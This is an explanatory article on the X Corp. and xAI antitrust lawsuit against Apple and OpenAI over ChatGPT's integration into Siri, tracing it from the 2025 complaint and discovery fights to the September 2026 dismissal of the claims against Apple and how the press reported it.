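# Why X Corp and xAI settled with Apple in September 2026: what was reported and what was said about the motive

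## The lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI, August to November 2025

*X Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Apple and OpenAI* is an antitrust lawsuit that two of Elon Musk's companies filed in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas, on 25 August 2025. They alleged that Apple and OpenAI had made an exclusive deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone, and that the deal kept rival chatbots from competing. In September 2026 they settled with Apple on undisclosed terms and continued their suit against OpenAI.

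X Corp. runs the social network X, formerly Twitter. xAI, which later became part of SpaceX and took the name SpaceXAI, makes Grok, a chatbot that people use through an iPhone app or inside X. Musk controls both companies. Apple makes the iPhone and runs the App Store, through which it distributes X and Grok to iPhone owners. It is also the partner of OpenAI, Grok's largest competitor. Musk founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others in 2015 as a nonprofit. Kalia (2025), in *Apple, OpenAI ask US judge to dismiss Musk's suit over competition claims*, noted that Musk was already suing OpenAI and Altman in California to stop the company from becoming a for-profit.

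Apple and OpenAI announced the ChatGPT integration on 10 June 2024. It covers iPhones, iPads and Macs, and users reach it mostly through Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Lovejoy's *Apple asks judge to dismiss absurd AI claim by Elon Musk* described ChatGPT as a fallback for queries that Siri cannot answer. The user gets ChatGPT's reply without opening a separate app. Someone who prefers Grok can download it and ask the same question there, but in 2025 Siri could not pass the question to Grok. Most of the lawsuit is about how much that difference matters.

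On the day the arrangement was announced, Musk posted a threat to ban Apple devices at his companies if Apple built OpenAI's technology into its operating system. OpenAI (2026) later quoted the post in a court brief. Musk went to court over the arrangement fourteen months after the announcement.

### From an App Store ranking to a lawsuit

The immediate dispute was about where Apple placed Musk's apps in the App Store. Fortune (2025) reported that late on 11 August 2025, Musk asked on X why Apple would not put X or Grok in the store's "Must Have" section when X was the top news app in the world and Grok the fifth most popular app overall. "Are you playing politics?" he wrote. He then accused Apple of making it "impossible for any AI company besides OpenAI to reach #1 in the App Store", called this an antitrust violation and promised immediate legal action.

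Musk offered no evidence for his accusation, according to The Tribune's *Are you playing politics*. The article also reported that ChatGPT ranked first among free iPhone apps in the US at the time, Grok fifth, and Google's chatbot Gemini 57th. Altman called the accusation a "remarkable claim" and said he had heard that Musk manipulated X to help his own companies and hurt competitors. Apple said it features thousands of apps through charts, algorithmic recommendations and lists that its experts pick by objective criteria.

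Taken literally, Musk's post was wrong. Engadget's *Elon Musk feels Apple favors OpenAI over xAI in App Store rankings* noted that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had reached first place in January 2025, seven months after Apple and OpenAI announced their deal. Gemini also reached first place, a few weeks after the post, and by the start of October it had stayed there for nearly two weeks, according to BGR's *Apple Asks Judge To Dismiss Elon Musk's xAI Lawsuit*. The charts are weaker evidence about the "Must Have" section, because Apple's staff choose its apps. BGR suggested an innocent reason for Grok's absence: in July the chatbot had produced racist and antisemitic answers, and in August xAI had added a "spicy mode" for sexual content. That was the writer's guess, and Apple's public statement did not mention Grok's content.

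Two weeks after the post, X Corp. and xAI filed a 61-page complaint. It still cited the rankings, but now as a supporting point. According to *xAI sues Apple and OpenAI* (Nusca, 2025), the suit centred on Apple's decision to make ChatGPT the "answer engine" of its operating system after Apple's own AI work had failed to impress. This was a more serious case than the one Musk had made on X, because it did not depend on the rankings.

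### The theory, and the answers to it

X Corp. and xAI's *Complaint* (2025) opens by calling the case "a tale of two monopolists joining forces". JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* reported that the plaintiffs put Apple's share of the US smartphone market at 65 percent and OpenAI's share of the market for generative AI chatbots at 80 percent. Such figures depend on how the market is defined, which is often the most contested question in an antitrust case. A large market share is not illegal in itself under US law. A plaintiff has to show that the company won or kept its position by shutting rivals out, or that it made an agreement that unreasonably restrained trade.

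The alleged agreement was the ChatGPT integration, which the plaintiffs called exclusive. ChatGPT was the only chatbot Apple had built into the iPhone's own software, so the plaintiffs said iPhone users had "no choice but to use ChatGPT" there, even if they preferred Grok.

Apple and OpenAI mainly disputed the claim that their agreement was exclusive. On 30 September 2025 both asked the judge to dismiss the case. Apple's lawyers wrote that the agreement was "expressly not exclusive" and that Apple was publicly known to be planning partnerships with other chatbots. The point about other partnerships had some basis, since Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had spoken earlier that year about talks with Apple over Gemini, as MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal* (2025) noted. Apple also argued that Musk's companies were in effect demanding that it work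 with every chatbot at the same time, whatever its quality, safety or commercial terms, and that no antitrust law requires this. According to MLex's *Apple moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over OpenAI agreement* (2025), Apple said most of the plaintiffs' case would fail if they could not show exclusivity. OpenAI added that material in the plaintiffs' own complaint contradicted the claim.

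According to MLex's *OpenAI files reply in support of dismissing X Corp. US antitrust claims* (2025), OpenAI said the plaintiffs were now calling the agreement's actual terms "legally irrelevant". That is an opponent's account and probably an unkind one, but the underlying position is not absurd. Courts can treat a deal as exclusive if it works that way in practice, even without an exclusivity clause, and in autumn 2025 ChatGPT was the only outside chatbot that Siri could call on. MLex reported Apple's reply that the plaintiffs had found no court that had ever accepted their version of the theory, and that every case they cited involved terms demanding exclusivity, expressly or in practice. Apple saw the deal as an ordinary product launch with more partners to follow, while Musk's companies saw the months or years before another partner arrived as the injury.

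Those months might matter because of prompts, the questions and instructions that people give a chatbot. A company can study prompts to learn what users want and use them to train better models. If Siri sends its difficult questions only to ChatGPT, OpenAI gets a stream of data that its rivals cannot see. The plaintiffs argued that this advantage would keep growing, since a better chatbot draws more users, who supply more prompts. They also said the partnership gave Apple an incentive to push ChatGPT up its app rankings.

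OpenAI argued that iPhone users can freely reach all of ChatGPT's competitors, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over Apple agreement* (2025). This is a good reply to the claim that users have no choice, but a weaker one to the claim about data. That claim depends on facts that were not public: how many Siri requests go to ChatGPT, what OpenAI may keep of them, and whether the amount is large compared with everything people type into ChatGPT directly.

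The plaintiffs claimed that the deal deprived Grok of training data and made it lose ground to ChatGPT. They also claimed that both Grok and X lost visibility because the deal left Apple with no reason to feature either app more prominently. Apple called the claims "speculation on top of speculation". OpenAI said the plaintiffs had shown no "non-speculative harm" from a feature that was only an option for some functions on some iPhones, and that they therefore lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case.

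This looks like the weakest part of the complaint. To collect damages, xAI would have to show that the integration sent OpenAI prompts that Grok might otherwise have received, that those prompts made ChatGPT noticeably better, that users stayed away from Grok as a result, and how much money xAI lost. It would also have to prove antitrust injury, a loss caused by reduced competition and not simply by a competitor's success.

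OpenAI also accused Musk of harassing it. It first responded to the filing by calling the suit "consistent with Mr. Musk's ongoing pattern of harassment", and in its September motion it accused him of "a campaign of lawfare", citing his earlier suits against the company. It had already countersued him for harassment in the California litigation. These accusations don't answer the antitrust claims, since a plaintiff with a grudge can still have a valid case, but they do show how the two defendants differed. The dispute with OpenAI predated the iPhone deal and spanned several lawsuits, while the complaint against Apple in Fort Worth concerned a particular product decision and the placement of two apps, both of which Apple could change.

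X Corp. and xAI sought billions of dollars in damages and an injunction, a court order that would end the arrangement. US antitrust law makes a sum that large easier to reach because a winning plaintiff collects three times its proven loss.

### Judge Pittman's rulings

The case went to Judge Mark Pittman, who first had to consider whether it belonged in Fort Worth, where none of the companies has its headquarters. In an order of 16 October 2025, Pittman (2025) called the city "an unexpected choice" but let the case stay. He added a footnote inviting X Corp., Apple and OpenAI to move there, with directions to the city's business services.

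On 13 November Pittman refused both requests to dismiss. A judge ruling on such a request assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy. A written ruling usually explains why the alleged facts are enough, which shows the parties which arguments the judge finds strong. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025) noted that Pittman did not explain his decision, though he told the parties to file further statements of their positions.

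The order, which 9to5Mac's *Apple and OpenAI fail to dismiss Elon Musk's antitrust lawsuit* reprinted, is a few sentences long. Pittman wrote that the issues were better suited to summary judgment, a later stage at which a judge can decide a case without a trial if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts. He also wrote that nobody should read the order as a judgment, or a "pre-judgment", on the merits. CTV News, carrying a Reuters report, called the order a preliminary victory for Musk, which it was in the sense that the suit survived. BGR had seen a strong chance that it would not. The order does not show whether Pittman believed the exclusivity theory, or doubted it and wanted to see the contract first.

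Its effect was more practical than legal, because Apple, OpenAI and the companies suing them now faced a long and expensive case.

### Discovery, settlement and dismissal

Much of the expense in a US lawsuit comes from discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over documents and testimony the other requests. A company that claims a rival's deal made its chatbot less competitive can expect demands for its internal messages about why the chatbot fell behind. Discovery also includes requests for admission, which are written statements that the other side must admit or deny. OpenAI served such requests on Musk's companies on 6 November 2025, a week before the ruling, and the disputes that followed continued into 2026.

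Most civil cases never reach trial. Many end in a settlement, a contract to stop litigating. In an ordinary dispute between companies, the parties can usually keep the terms secret, and they do not need the judge's approval. A plaintiff suing several defendants may settle with one and continue against the rest.

Defendants often settle by paying the plaintiff, but they can also settle without paying, by promising to do something such as changing a contract or giving the plaintiff access to a product. Or the plaintiff may give up its claim in return for the defendant giving up any claims of its own or any attempt to recover its costs, which spares both sides further legal fees and discovery requests. A plaintiff can also drop a claim without any agreement, because the evidence turned out to be weak, the case costs more than it is likely to bring in, or the plaintiff now wants the defendant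 as a business partner.

Court records of these different endings can look almost the same. After a dismissal without prejudice, the plaintiff can bring the claim again if the legal deadline has not passed, while a dismissal with prejudice ends the claim for good. Defendants who settle nearly always insist on dismissal with prejudice, because otherwise the plaintiff could sue again. But a plaintiff who has given up may also accept it, so readers can't tell from the words "with prejudice" on a court filing whether the defendant gave anything in return.

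## What changed between the companies, January to early September 2026

By late January 2026, less than five months into the Texas case, the docket had more than 135 entries, many about discovery. Judge Pittman had passed the discovery disputes to Hal R. Ray Jr., a magistrate judge who handles preliminary matters for the presiding judge.

### Source code and disappearing messages

Musk's companies said they needed OpenAI's source code to answer a possible defence that Apple could not have built Grok into the iPhone. OpenAI replied that it had already handed over technical documents on the interfaces the integration used. It also offered either to agree that neither side would use source code as evidence or to give up any infeasibility argument that depended on the code. Musk's companies rejected both offers.

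Ray refused the request on 22 January. His *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2026) found the code irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok. Even if it were relevant, he wrote, the plaintiffs should first have tried to get the information without such sensitive material. The ruling spared OpenAI from showing its code to a direct competitor. It probably hurt Musk's companies less than it helped OpenAI, because they could still look for evidence about feasibility elsewhere. 9to5Mac's *Judge denies Musk's bid to force OpenAI to hand over source code* interpreted OpenAI as arguing that integrating Grok was technically impossible. If so, OpenAI was willing to drop at least part of that argument to protect its code.

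The plaintiffs had also requested evidence from at least eight foreign companies behind "super apps", which combine services such as messaging and payments. A week before Ray's ruling, South Korea's government refused their request for documents from Kakao, calling it too broad. MacTech later reported that Singapore had also refused a request.

On 2 February OpenAI asked the court to act against xAI over messages that no longer existed, accusing it of the "systematic and intentional destruction of documents". Its main evidence was a sworn declaration from xAI's former chief financial officer, who had worked there from April to July 2025, just before the lawsuit. He said that people at the company communicated by disappearing messages by default. He had discussed business with Musk only on Signal and X's own messaging service, XChat, he said, and Musk had set the messages to delete themselves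 within a week. They discussed how well Grok performed against ChatGPT and other competitors, among other subjects, which bears directly on the plaintiffs' claim that the iPhone deal had held Grok back. He did not recall anyone telling him to keep documents, although xAI and Musk were already suing OpenAI in another case.

This witness worked for OpenAI by the time of the brief, which is a reason for some caution, and his view that Musk chose these settings so that no record would survive is an interpretation. But he knew first-hand how he and Musk communicated, and his account is specific. OpenAI could also point to a Delaware judge's 2022 conclusion, in Twitter's suit against Musk, that people on Musk's side had probably let relevant Signal messages auto-delete.

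According to OpenAI, the plaintiffs had so far produced a few corporate policies and no internal emails or messages. When OpenAI asked them to admit or deny that their executives used disappearing messages for relevant business, they first refused to answer. They later denied it, saying they knew of no such messages. OpenAI's motion asked the court to treat these answers as admissions and to forbid further deletion. If a US court finds that a party deleted messages to keep them out of a case, it can let the jury assume the messages were unfavourable to that party.

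### Executives' files and Musk's email

The parties filed a new round of motions in April. OpenAI asked for Musk's email from Tesla and SpaceX, which he also runs. The plaintiffs filed motions against both defendants, and Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al* quoted them as saying that OpenAI had "persistently evaded" discovery. Later that month, Apple asked the court to stop X from questioning Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, under oath in a pretrial deposition. By the time Ray held a hearing on 13 May, OpenAI and the plaintiffs had resolved most of their disputes, but those over Musk's email and the demands on Apple remained.

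Ray ruled the same day in a second *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. He told Apple to search the files of Craig Federighi, its head of software, and hand over relevant documents by 17 June. He wrote that Federighi had probably been a key decision-maker on the ChatGPT integration. Ray refused to add Cook's files to the search because the plaintiffs had not explained what they would find there that was not in Federighi's.

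The order also gave Musk's companies some documents about Apple's newer partnership with Google. They had asked how that agreement came about, what happened in the negotiations and whether other companies had competed for it. Ray thought this too broad and ordered Apple to produce only the documents that referred to possible exclusivity clauses for the supplier of AI in its products, also by 17 June. Apple also had to keep producing weekly "integration reports" until 31 July.

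These parts of the order burdened Apple, but Apple won some important points. Ray refused to make it search for general material on smartphone competition, such as iPhone sales and market share, because he saw the case as being about the integration of OpenAI's software. That was awkward for the plaintiffs, who had accused Apple of protecting a smartphone monopoly. He required Apple to hand over its rules for employees' use of chatbots, but not its internal documents about those rules.

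The other main part of the order went against Musk, requiring his companies to produce relevant messages from his Tesla and SpaceX accounts by 3 June. According to 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails*, their lawyers had argued that this email was outside their control because they did not represent Tesla or SpaceX. Ray answered that Musk controlled the accounts himself. The plaintiffs objected and asked Pittman to suspend the order.

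While they waited, the two sides fought over depositions. On 26 May, Apple and OpenAI jointly complained that X would not schedule the required number, Brewer (2026) reported in *Apple, OpenAI Say X Is Refusing To Allow Some Depositions*. X replied in a filing that the defendants' request was "simply opportunism at its most brazen", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Musk Emails Take Center Stage in X's Antitrust Suit* (2026). Apple and OpenAI were still working together against the plaintiffs at this point.

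In early June Pittman upheld the email order. He saw "reason to believe" that Musk might be doing X or xAI business through the Tesla and SpaceX accounts, and noted that xAI's chief financial officer had sent financial updates to Musk's SpaceX address. So some xAI business was done by email, even if disappearing messages were the norm there. OpenAI had asked for this material, and a settlement with Apple alone would not release Musk's companies from the order.

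MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements set for Oct 2026* (2025) reported that discovery was originally due to end on 22 May 2026 and that the trial would fall in a four-week period starting on 19 October. A later schedule extended discovery to 31 July. If the October date still stood in September, the settlement came five weeks before the earliest trial date. But a judge who adds ten weeks to discovery often moves the trial too, and the May order gives only the new discovery deadline. Either way, the deadlines for Federighi's files, the Google documents and Musk's email had all passed by September, and unless the court granted further extensions, both sides should have finished most of discovery.

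### Gemini and the claim of exclusivity

In November 2025, OpenAI was the only chatbot maker Apple had a deal with for use in Siri, according to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025). By mid-April 2026, Apple also had an agreement with Google, and Musk's companies were demanding an unredacted copy. They dropped that demand at the May hearing. They told the court that OpenAI was using the agreement in its defence.

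The agreement lets Apple use Google's Gemini in the new Siri. Kitson (2026), in *Musk withdraws lawsuit against Apple over OpenAI deal*, reported that Apple had developed the new assistant itself, with Gemini running some components, and that the assistant's US launch coincided with the settlement. Apple released iOS 27, the new iPhone operating system, on 14 September.

ChatGPT is a separate chatbot that Siri can consult, while Gemini works inside the new Siri, so people may use Gemini without choosing or noticing it. The Google deal shows that Apple was free to use another company's AI in Siri, but not that another chatbot could have had ChatGPT's place. The deal therefore supports Apple's claim that it had not promised OpenAI exclusivity.

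Judging that requires knowing whether Siri in iOS 27 can also pass questions to other chatbots, particularly Grok. Kitson mentioned only Gemini and did not indicate that Grok had been added to Siri. The answer matters more for the injunction than for the damages that Musk's companies wanted.

Damages depend on what had already happened. If the deal with OpenAI unlawfully kept Grok out of Siri in 2025, a deal with Google in 2026 could not restore the users and prompts Grok had missed. The Google deal might limit the period for which the plaintiffs could claim losses, and it would help the defendants argue that their contract had never required exclusivity. The plaintiffs could answer that the contract may have been exclusive at first, and that Apple may have renegotiated it or waited for a clause to expire. The documents on exclusivity clauses could have mattered on this point. They might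 also have revealed such a clause in the Google agreement, which would have suggested that Apple preferred a single supplier for each job. But that would have been an odd basis for a claim against OpenAI, and Google was not a defendant.

The request for an injunction was more vulnerable to changes in Siri. Under US antitrust law, a plaintiff seeking an injunction must show that it faces a threat of further harm. If iOS 27 let iPhone owners use Grok through Siri on the same terms as ChatGPT, an injunction would have had almost nothing left to prohibit. A court could still have issued one if Apple seemed likely to return to its old conduct, but the plaintiffs would have had to explain why they expected Apple to shut Grok out again. If ChatGPT was still the only chatbot that Siri could pass questions to, they could have argued that their exclusion continued, and even that it had become worse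 because Google now had a place in Siri too.

### xAI joins SpaceX, and Musk loses to OpenAI

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI on 2 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Paperwork Draws Disclosure Scrutiny* (2026). OpenAI filed its brief about deleted messages the same day. xAI had already merged with X, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), so SpaceX then owned both plaintiffs in the Texas case. In early May Musk said that xAI would no longer be a separate company. By September it appeared in the litigation as SpaceXAI, the name used in Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026).

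SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed confidentially with the US securities regulator on 1 April and made the filing public on 20 May. Axios expected the largest stock market debut ever. According to the Washington Examiner's *SpaceX confirms IPO filing after Musk's OpenAI court loss*, the company was aiming for 12 June, Musk would keep 85 percent of the voting power, and the combined business might be worth as much as $2 trillion. X Corp. and xAI were private companies under Musk's control when they sued Apple and OpenAI. Once SpaceX sold shares to the public, its outside investors would have an interest in the case too.

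SOC Investment Group, a shareholder organisation, complained in June that SpaceX's paperwork did not mention how many of xAI's co-founders had left after the acquisition. Grok had also caused trouble with regulators by making sexualised images of people. The Jerusalem Post reported that one group of researchers estimated there were about three million of these images, and that US lawmakers demanded that Apple and Google remove both Grok and X from their app stores. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. In its filing, SpaceX warned investors about its access to markets, and the newspaper connected the warning to investigations in several countries. Musk's companies therefore depended on Apple to keep Grok available on the iPhone while they were suing Apple over Grok's place there.

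Musk's other disputes with OpenAI were going badly. On 18 May a California jury rejected his claims that Sam Altman had betrayed OpenAI's nonprofit mission for personal gain. The verdict did not address the iPhone dispute, and Musk promised to appeal.

A second defeat came four weeks later, in xAI's suit against OpenAI over trade secrets that xAI said former employees had taken with them. According to Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*, a federal judge in California dismissed the suit on 15 June and did not let xAI revise its complaint again. The judge found that xAI had still not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used xAI's confidential information. The antitrust suit in Fort Worth had already survived this stage.

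### Apple sues OpenAI

On 10 July 2026 Apple filed its own trade secrets case against OpenAI in federal court in San Jose, California. Apple mainly alleged that former employees had taken confidential information and that OpenAI was using it to develop consumer devices. Apple also sued io Products, a company in OpenAI's hardware business, and two of its former employees, OpenAI hardware chief Tang Tan and engineer Chang Liu. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), the complaint alleges that the two men used Apple's information to help develop hardware and to learn more from Apple employees in job interviews, and that they taught new recruits how to avoid scrutiny when leaving Apple.

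OpenAI denied this. In a public reply on 3 August, OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) called the lawsuit "careless, aggressive and oddly personal" and said the company neither had nor wanted Apple's trade secrets. OpenAI also published messages in which Apple employees asked Liu for help with files and technical details after he had left. These requests make it harder to treat all of Liu's contact with Apple's information as theft. But OpenAI chose which messages to publish, and they don't settle whether Liu also used Apple's files in his new job. On 6 August, OpenAI asked the judge, Edward Davila, to dismiss the case.

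Apple meanwhile sought a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case is ongoing. It said it had first offered OpenAI a way to avoid the request. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI accepted three of Apple's five demands: to stop accessing or using Apple's confidential information, to halt any continuing use or disclosure, and to preserve evidence. The companies could not agree on forensic inspections or a search of OpenAI's systems. By 26 August Apple was accusing OpenAI of delay, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI's lawsuit delays cause more harm every day, says Apple* (2026).

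In late May Apple and OpenAI were filing joint complaints against X in Texas. By August they were still co-defendants there but opponents in California. Their ChatGPT partnership had not ended, and both still had reason to deny in the Texas case that it was exclusive.

Davila's first important rulings came in October, a month after Musk's companies settled with Apple, so they cannot have influenced that decision. On 13 October he ordered OpenAI and the other defendants to hand over some evidence sooner, including copies of devices that they had already collected and the documents they had used to interview job candidates from Apple. He refused Apple's request for all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries for consumer devices, and said the request belonged in ordinary discovery.

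At a hearing the next day, the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction against the use of its secrets, though he called one of its proposals for forensic inspection a "huge ask". Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) also reported a new accusation by OpenAI that an employee who had left it to return to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts. Apple said it had found nothing to support this.

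OpenAI also agreed in October not to use the disputed secrets and to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices for forensic examination, as Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. Later that month, the court ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

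## The filing of 14 September 2026 and the first reports

On Monday 14 September 2026, the day Apple released iOS 27, lawyers for Musk's companies X Corp. and SpaceXAI asked Judge Pittman in Texas to dismiss the companies' claims against Apple with prejudice, which would stop them from bringing the claims again. "Plaintiffs have resolved their claims in this Action against Defendant Apple Inc.," the lawyers wrote, according to *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (Katz, 2026). They disclosed no terms. Apple did not oppose the motion, and Pittman granted it the same day, leaving the claims against OpenAI in place. Apple had by then been suing OpenAI in California for two months.

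### What the dismissal did

At this stage Musk's companies could not take Apple out of the lawsuit on their own. Under the federal rules, a plaintiff can drop a claim by giving notice only until the defendant answers the complaint or asks for summary judgment. After that, the plaintiff needs either a document signed by every party that has appeared in the case or an order from the judge. OpenAI would have had to sign the document as well as Apple. That is probably why Musk's companies filed a motion, which Pittman could grant without OpenAI's agreement.

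A judge considering such a motion mainly asks whether dismissal would unfairly harm another party, not whether the claims have merit. Apple was about to get a permanent release, so it had little reason to object. Pittman's order therefore doesn't show what he thought of the claims or of any agreement behind the motion. Constantin (2026), in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*, wrote on the day that a voluntary dismissal is not a finding. The claims against Apple ended without a ruling on whether the ChatGPT integration was legal.

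The dismissal bound only the plaintiffs, so another chatbot maker could still bring a similar case, and regulators could bring their own challenges. Constantin pointed to the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on the largest digital platforms. The law can cover virtual assistants, but the European Commission had never applied it to one. In March, European broadcasters had asked the Commission to do so, citing Siri as one example.

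The dismissal probably reduced the damages Musk's companies could recover by less than it might seem. US antitrust law makes each participant in an unlawful agreement liable for all the harm the agreement caused, so the companies could still try to collect the full tripled damages from OpenAI, minus anything Apple had paid them.

X Corp and xAI gave up more on the injunction. Apple controls Siri, and once it was no longer a defendant, Pittman would have had difficulty ordering it to treat Grok and ChatGPT alike. He could still bar OpenAI from enforcing an exclusive arrangement if the plaintiffs proved that one existed. But OpenAI had denied its existence since 2025, and such an order would not by itself put Grok into Siri. Musk's companies now needed Apple's agreement for that.

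Reuters did not mention in its first report how the legal costs were split, which might have hinted at which side had the stronger position. In most US lawsuits each side pays its own lawyers. Antitrust law makes an exception for a successful plaintiff, who can recover lawyers' fees from the defendant. A successful defendant can usually recover only smaller costs, such as court fees and transcripts. If Apple had paid the plaintiffs' lawyers, that would suggest it had wanted to be rid of the case. If each side paid its own costs, as is more common, that would reveal much less, because the companies could still have agreed on a payment in their private contract.

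### Reuters and Bloomberg

Reuters had reported the settlement by 9:49 a.m. Fort Worth time. By then the Pakistani newspaper The News International had also published *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI settle federal antitrust lawsuit against Apple* (2026), which repeated most of the Reuters text, including the words "opens new tab", apparently left over from a link on the Reuters website.

In a short Reuters report, which Claims Journal carried in full, Mike Scarcella wrote that X and SpaceXAI had "resolved their lawsuit" and moved to dismiss it, and that they would continue to pursue their claims against OpenAI. The filing, he wrote, did not give reasons for the dismissal or say whether the companies had reached a settlement. Apple, OpenAI and Musk's companies "did not immediately respond to requests for comment", a standard phrase meaning only that none had responded in the short time before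 publication, not that they had refused to explain themselves.

According to Constantin, Bloomberg also reported that xAI and X Corp. had asked the judge to dismiss their antitrust claims against Apple. The claims against OpenAI still stood. Constantin cited no explanation from Bloomberg for the decision, and wrote that nobody had said what the companies had agreed. That wording assumes there was an agreement, which goes slightly further than Reuters did.

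In its opening sentence, Reuters first reported that the companies had resolved "their lawsuit". It corrected this ambiguity by changing the phrase to "their claims against Apple" in the version that appeared the next day in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). The new wording was closer to the lawyers' sentence and made clear that the lawsuit was continuing. Reuters still reported that the filing did not indicate whether there had been a settlement.

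Katz's article for the entertainment news site TheWrap came out just after 5 p.m. Fort Worth time, late enough to cover the full day's events. It reported Pittman's order, Apple's decision not to oppose the motion and the request for dismissal with prejudice. The News International had said the companies had not yet disclosed that last point, so its writer had probably not seen the motion. Katz also reported that OpenAI was already asking to see the agreement.

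### Resolve, settle, withdraw, walk away

The headlines gave conflicting accounts of what had happened. Reuters and Katz used "resolve", which was the safest choice because it came from the motion. The word means that the dispute is over, without specifying whether Apple paid, the plaintiffs gave up, or both sides compromised.

Engadget and AppleInsider described the filing in procedural terms. Engadget published *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI just moved to dismiss their lawsuit* (Bonk, 2026) around midday, and AppleInsider ran *Elon Musk's X corp files to dismiss App Store favoritism case* (2026). Both headlines were accurate when published, but "moved to dismiss" might have confused readers who knew that Apple and OpenAI had done the same a year earlier. Those motions were meant to defeat the plaintiffs' claims, whereas the plaintiffs were now ending the case themselves. Both headlines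 also left out the word "resolved", the motion's only hint of an agreement.

A bigger problem with AppleInsider's headline was that it described the case as being about "App Store favoritism", which was Musk's first complaint on X. Engadget's summary likewise mentioned only the suppression of apps like Grok in the App Store. Readers of these summaries might guess that Apple offered Grok a better position in the store to settle the case, but the lawsuit was mainly about access to Siri.

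"Settle" is a stronger claim than "resolve", because a settlement requires both sides to agree. The News International used "settle" in its headline and wrote of a "sudden settlement", although its article repeated Reuters' statement that the filing did not say whether there had been one. The paper turned out to be right about the settlement but was wrong to add that the litigation was over, since the same article reported that the claims against OpenAI would continue.

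"Withdraw" and "walk away" suggest that Musk gave up unilaterally and got nothing. Kitson used "withdraws" in a headline and wrote that Musk had "decided to withdraw" the suit, but then described the dispute with Apple as settled. Both can be true, since plaintiffs often withdraw a suit as part of a settlement, but someone who read only the headline would have thought Musk had simply given up.

Qureshi (2026), in *Musk’s X Corp and xAI Walk Away From Massive Apple Lawsuit*, went further and wrote that Apple was getting "a free pass out of the courtroom". Qureshi acknowledged that the court papers did not specify whether any money had changed hands, or whether Apple had made concessions about how it treats rival AI models on the iPhone. People outside the companies therefore could not tell whether Apple had given anything in return for the dismissal. AppleInsider's *Musk doesn't get to just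 walk away from his Apple lawsuit* (2026) repeated the "free pass" phrase two days later, after Pittman had granted the dismissal.

"Drop" better describes how an earlier Musk lawsuit ended. In June 2024 he dropped a case against OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, one day before a San Francisco court was to consider dismissing it. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reported that the dismissal was without prejudice. Musk sued again in federal court within months and lost that second case in May 2026.

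### Signs of an agreement

The comparison with 2024 makes it more likely that Musk's companies had a deal with Apple. When Musk dropped the 2024 case, he kept the right to refile it. In September 2026 his companies gave up the right to refile after a year of gathering evidence, and a plaintiff with a live claim would normally want something in return.

But X Corp and xAI might have accepted very little. When a plaintiff tries to drop a case late while keeping the right to sue again, the judge can refuse or impose conditions, such as paying some of the defendant's expenses. Apple could have asked for either. Offering a permanent dismissal was the easiest way to avoid that dispute, so a plaintiff who had lost confidence in the claims would also have had reason to offer one.

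The word "resolved" is a somewhat better clue. If Musk's companies had simply given up, their lawyers could have asked for the dismissal without describing the claims as resolved. Lawyers tend to use the word when the two sides have come to terms, but it doesn't reveal what the terms are. It would be accurate whether Apple had paid a large sum or the companies had merely agreed to stop spending money on the case.

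Apple had ended another dispute in a similar way the previous autumn, when it and Headwater Research, which had accused it of infringing patents on push notifications, asked courts in California and Texas to dismiss their competing lawsuits. Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Headwater Resolve Remote Notification Tech Patent Suits* (2025) also used "resolve" in its headline, but those companies told the courts that they had settled and that each would bear its own fees and costs. Musk's companies did not say in their motion that they had settled, so Reuters was right to be careful. The Headwater filings do not show whether Apple paid for a licence or Headwater gave up, so a fuller motion in Fort Worth might not have revealed much more about the terms.

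Apple's decision not to oppose the motion is little evidence of a deal, because Apple was getting a permanent end to the claims and would have welcomed that with or without one. At most, the decision suggests that Apple was satisfied with the arrangement on costs or did not think they were worth arguing about.

Doubt about whether there was a settlement did not last long. Katz's article that afternoon already referred to the companies' "undisclosed agreement", and within four days AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) reported that the judge had refused OpenAI's request to reveal the terms.

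## OpenAI's attempt to see the agreement, 14 to 18 September 2026

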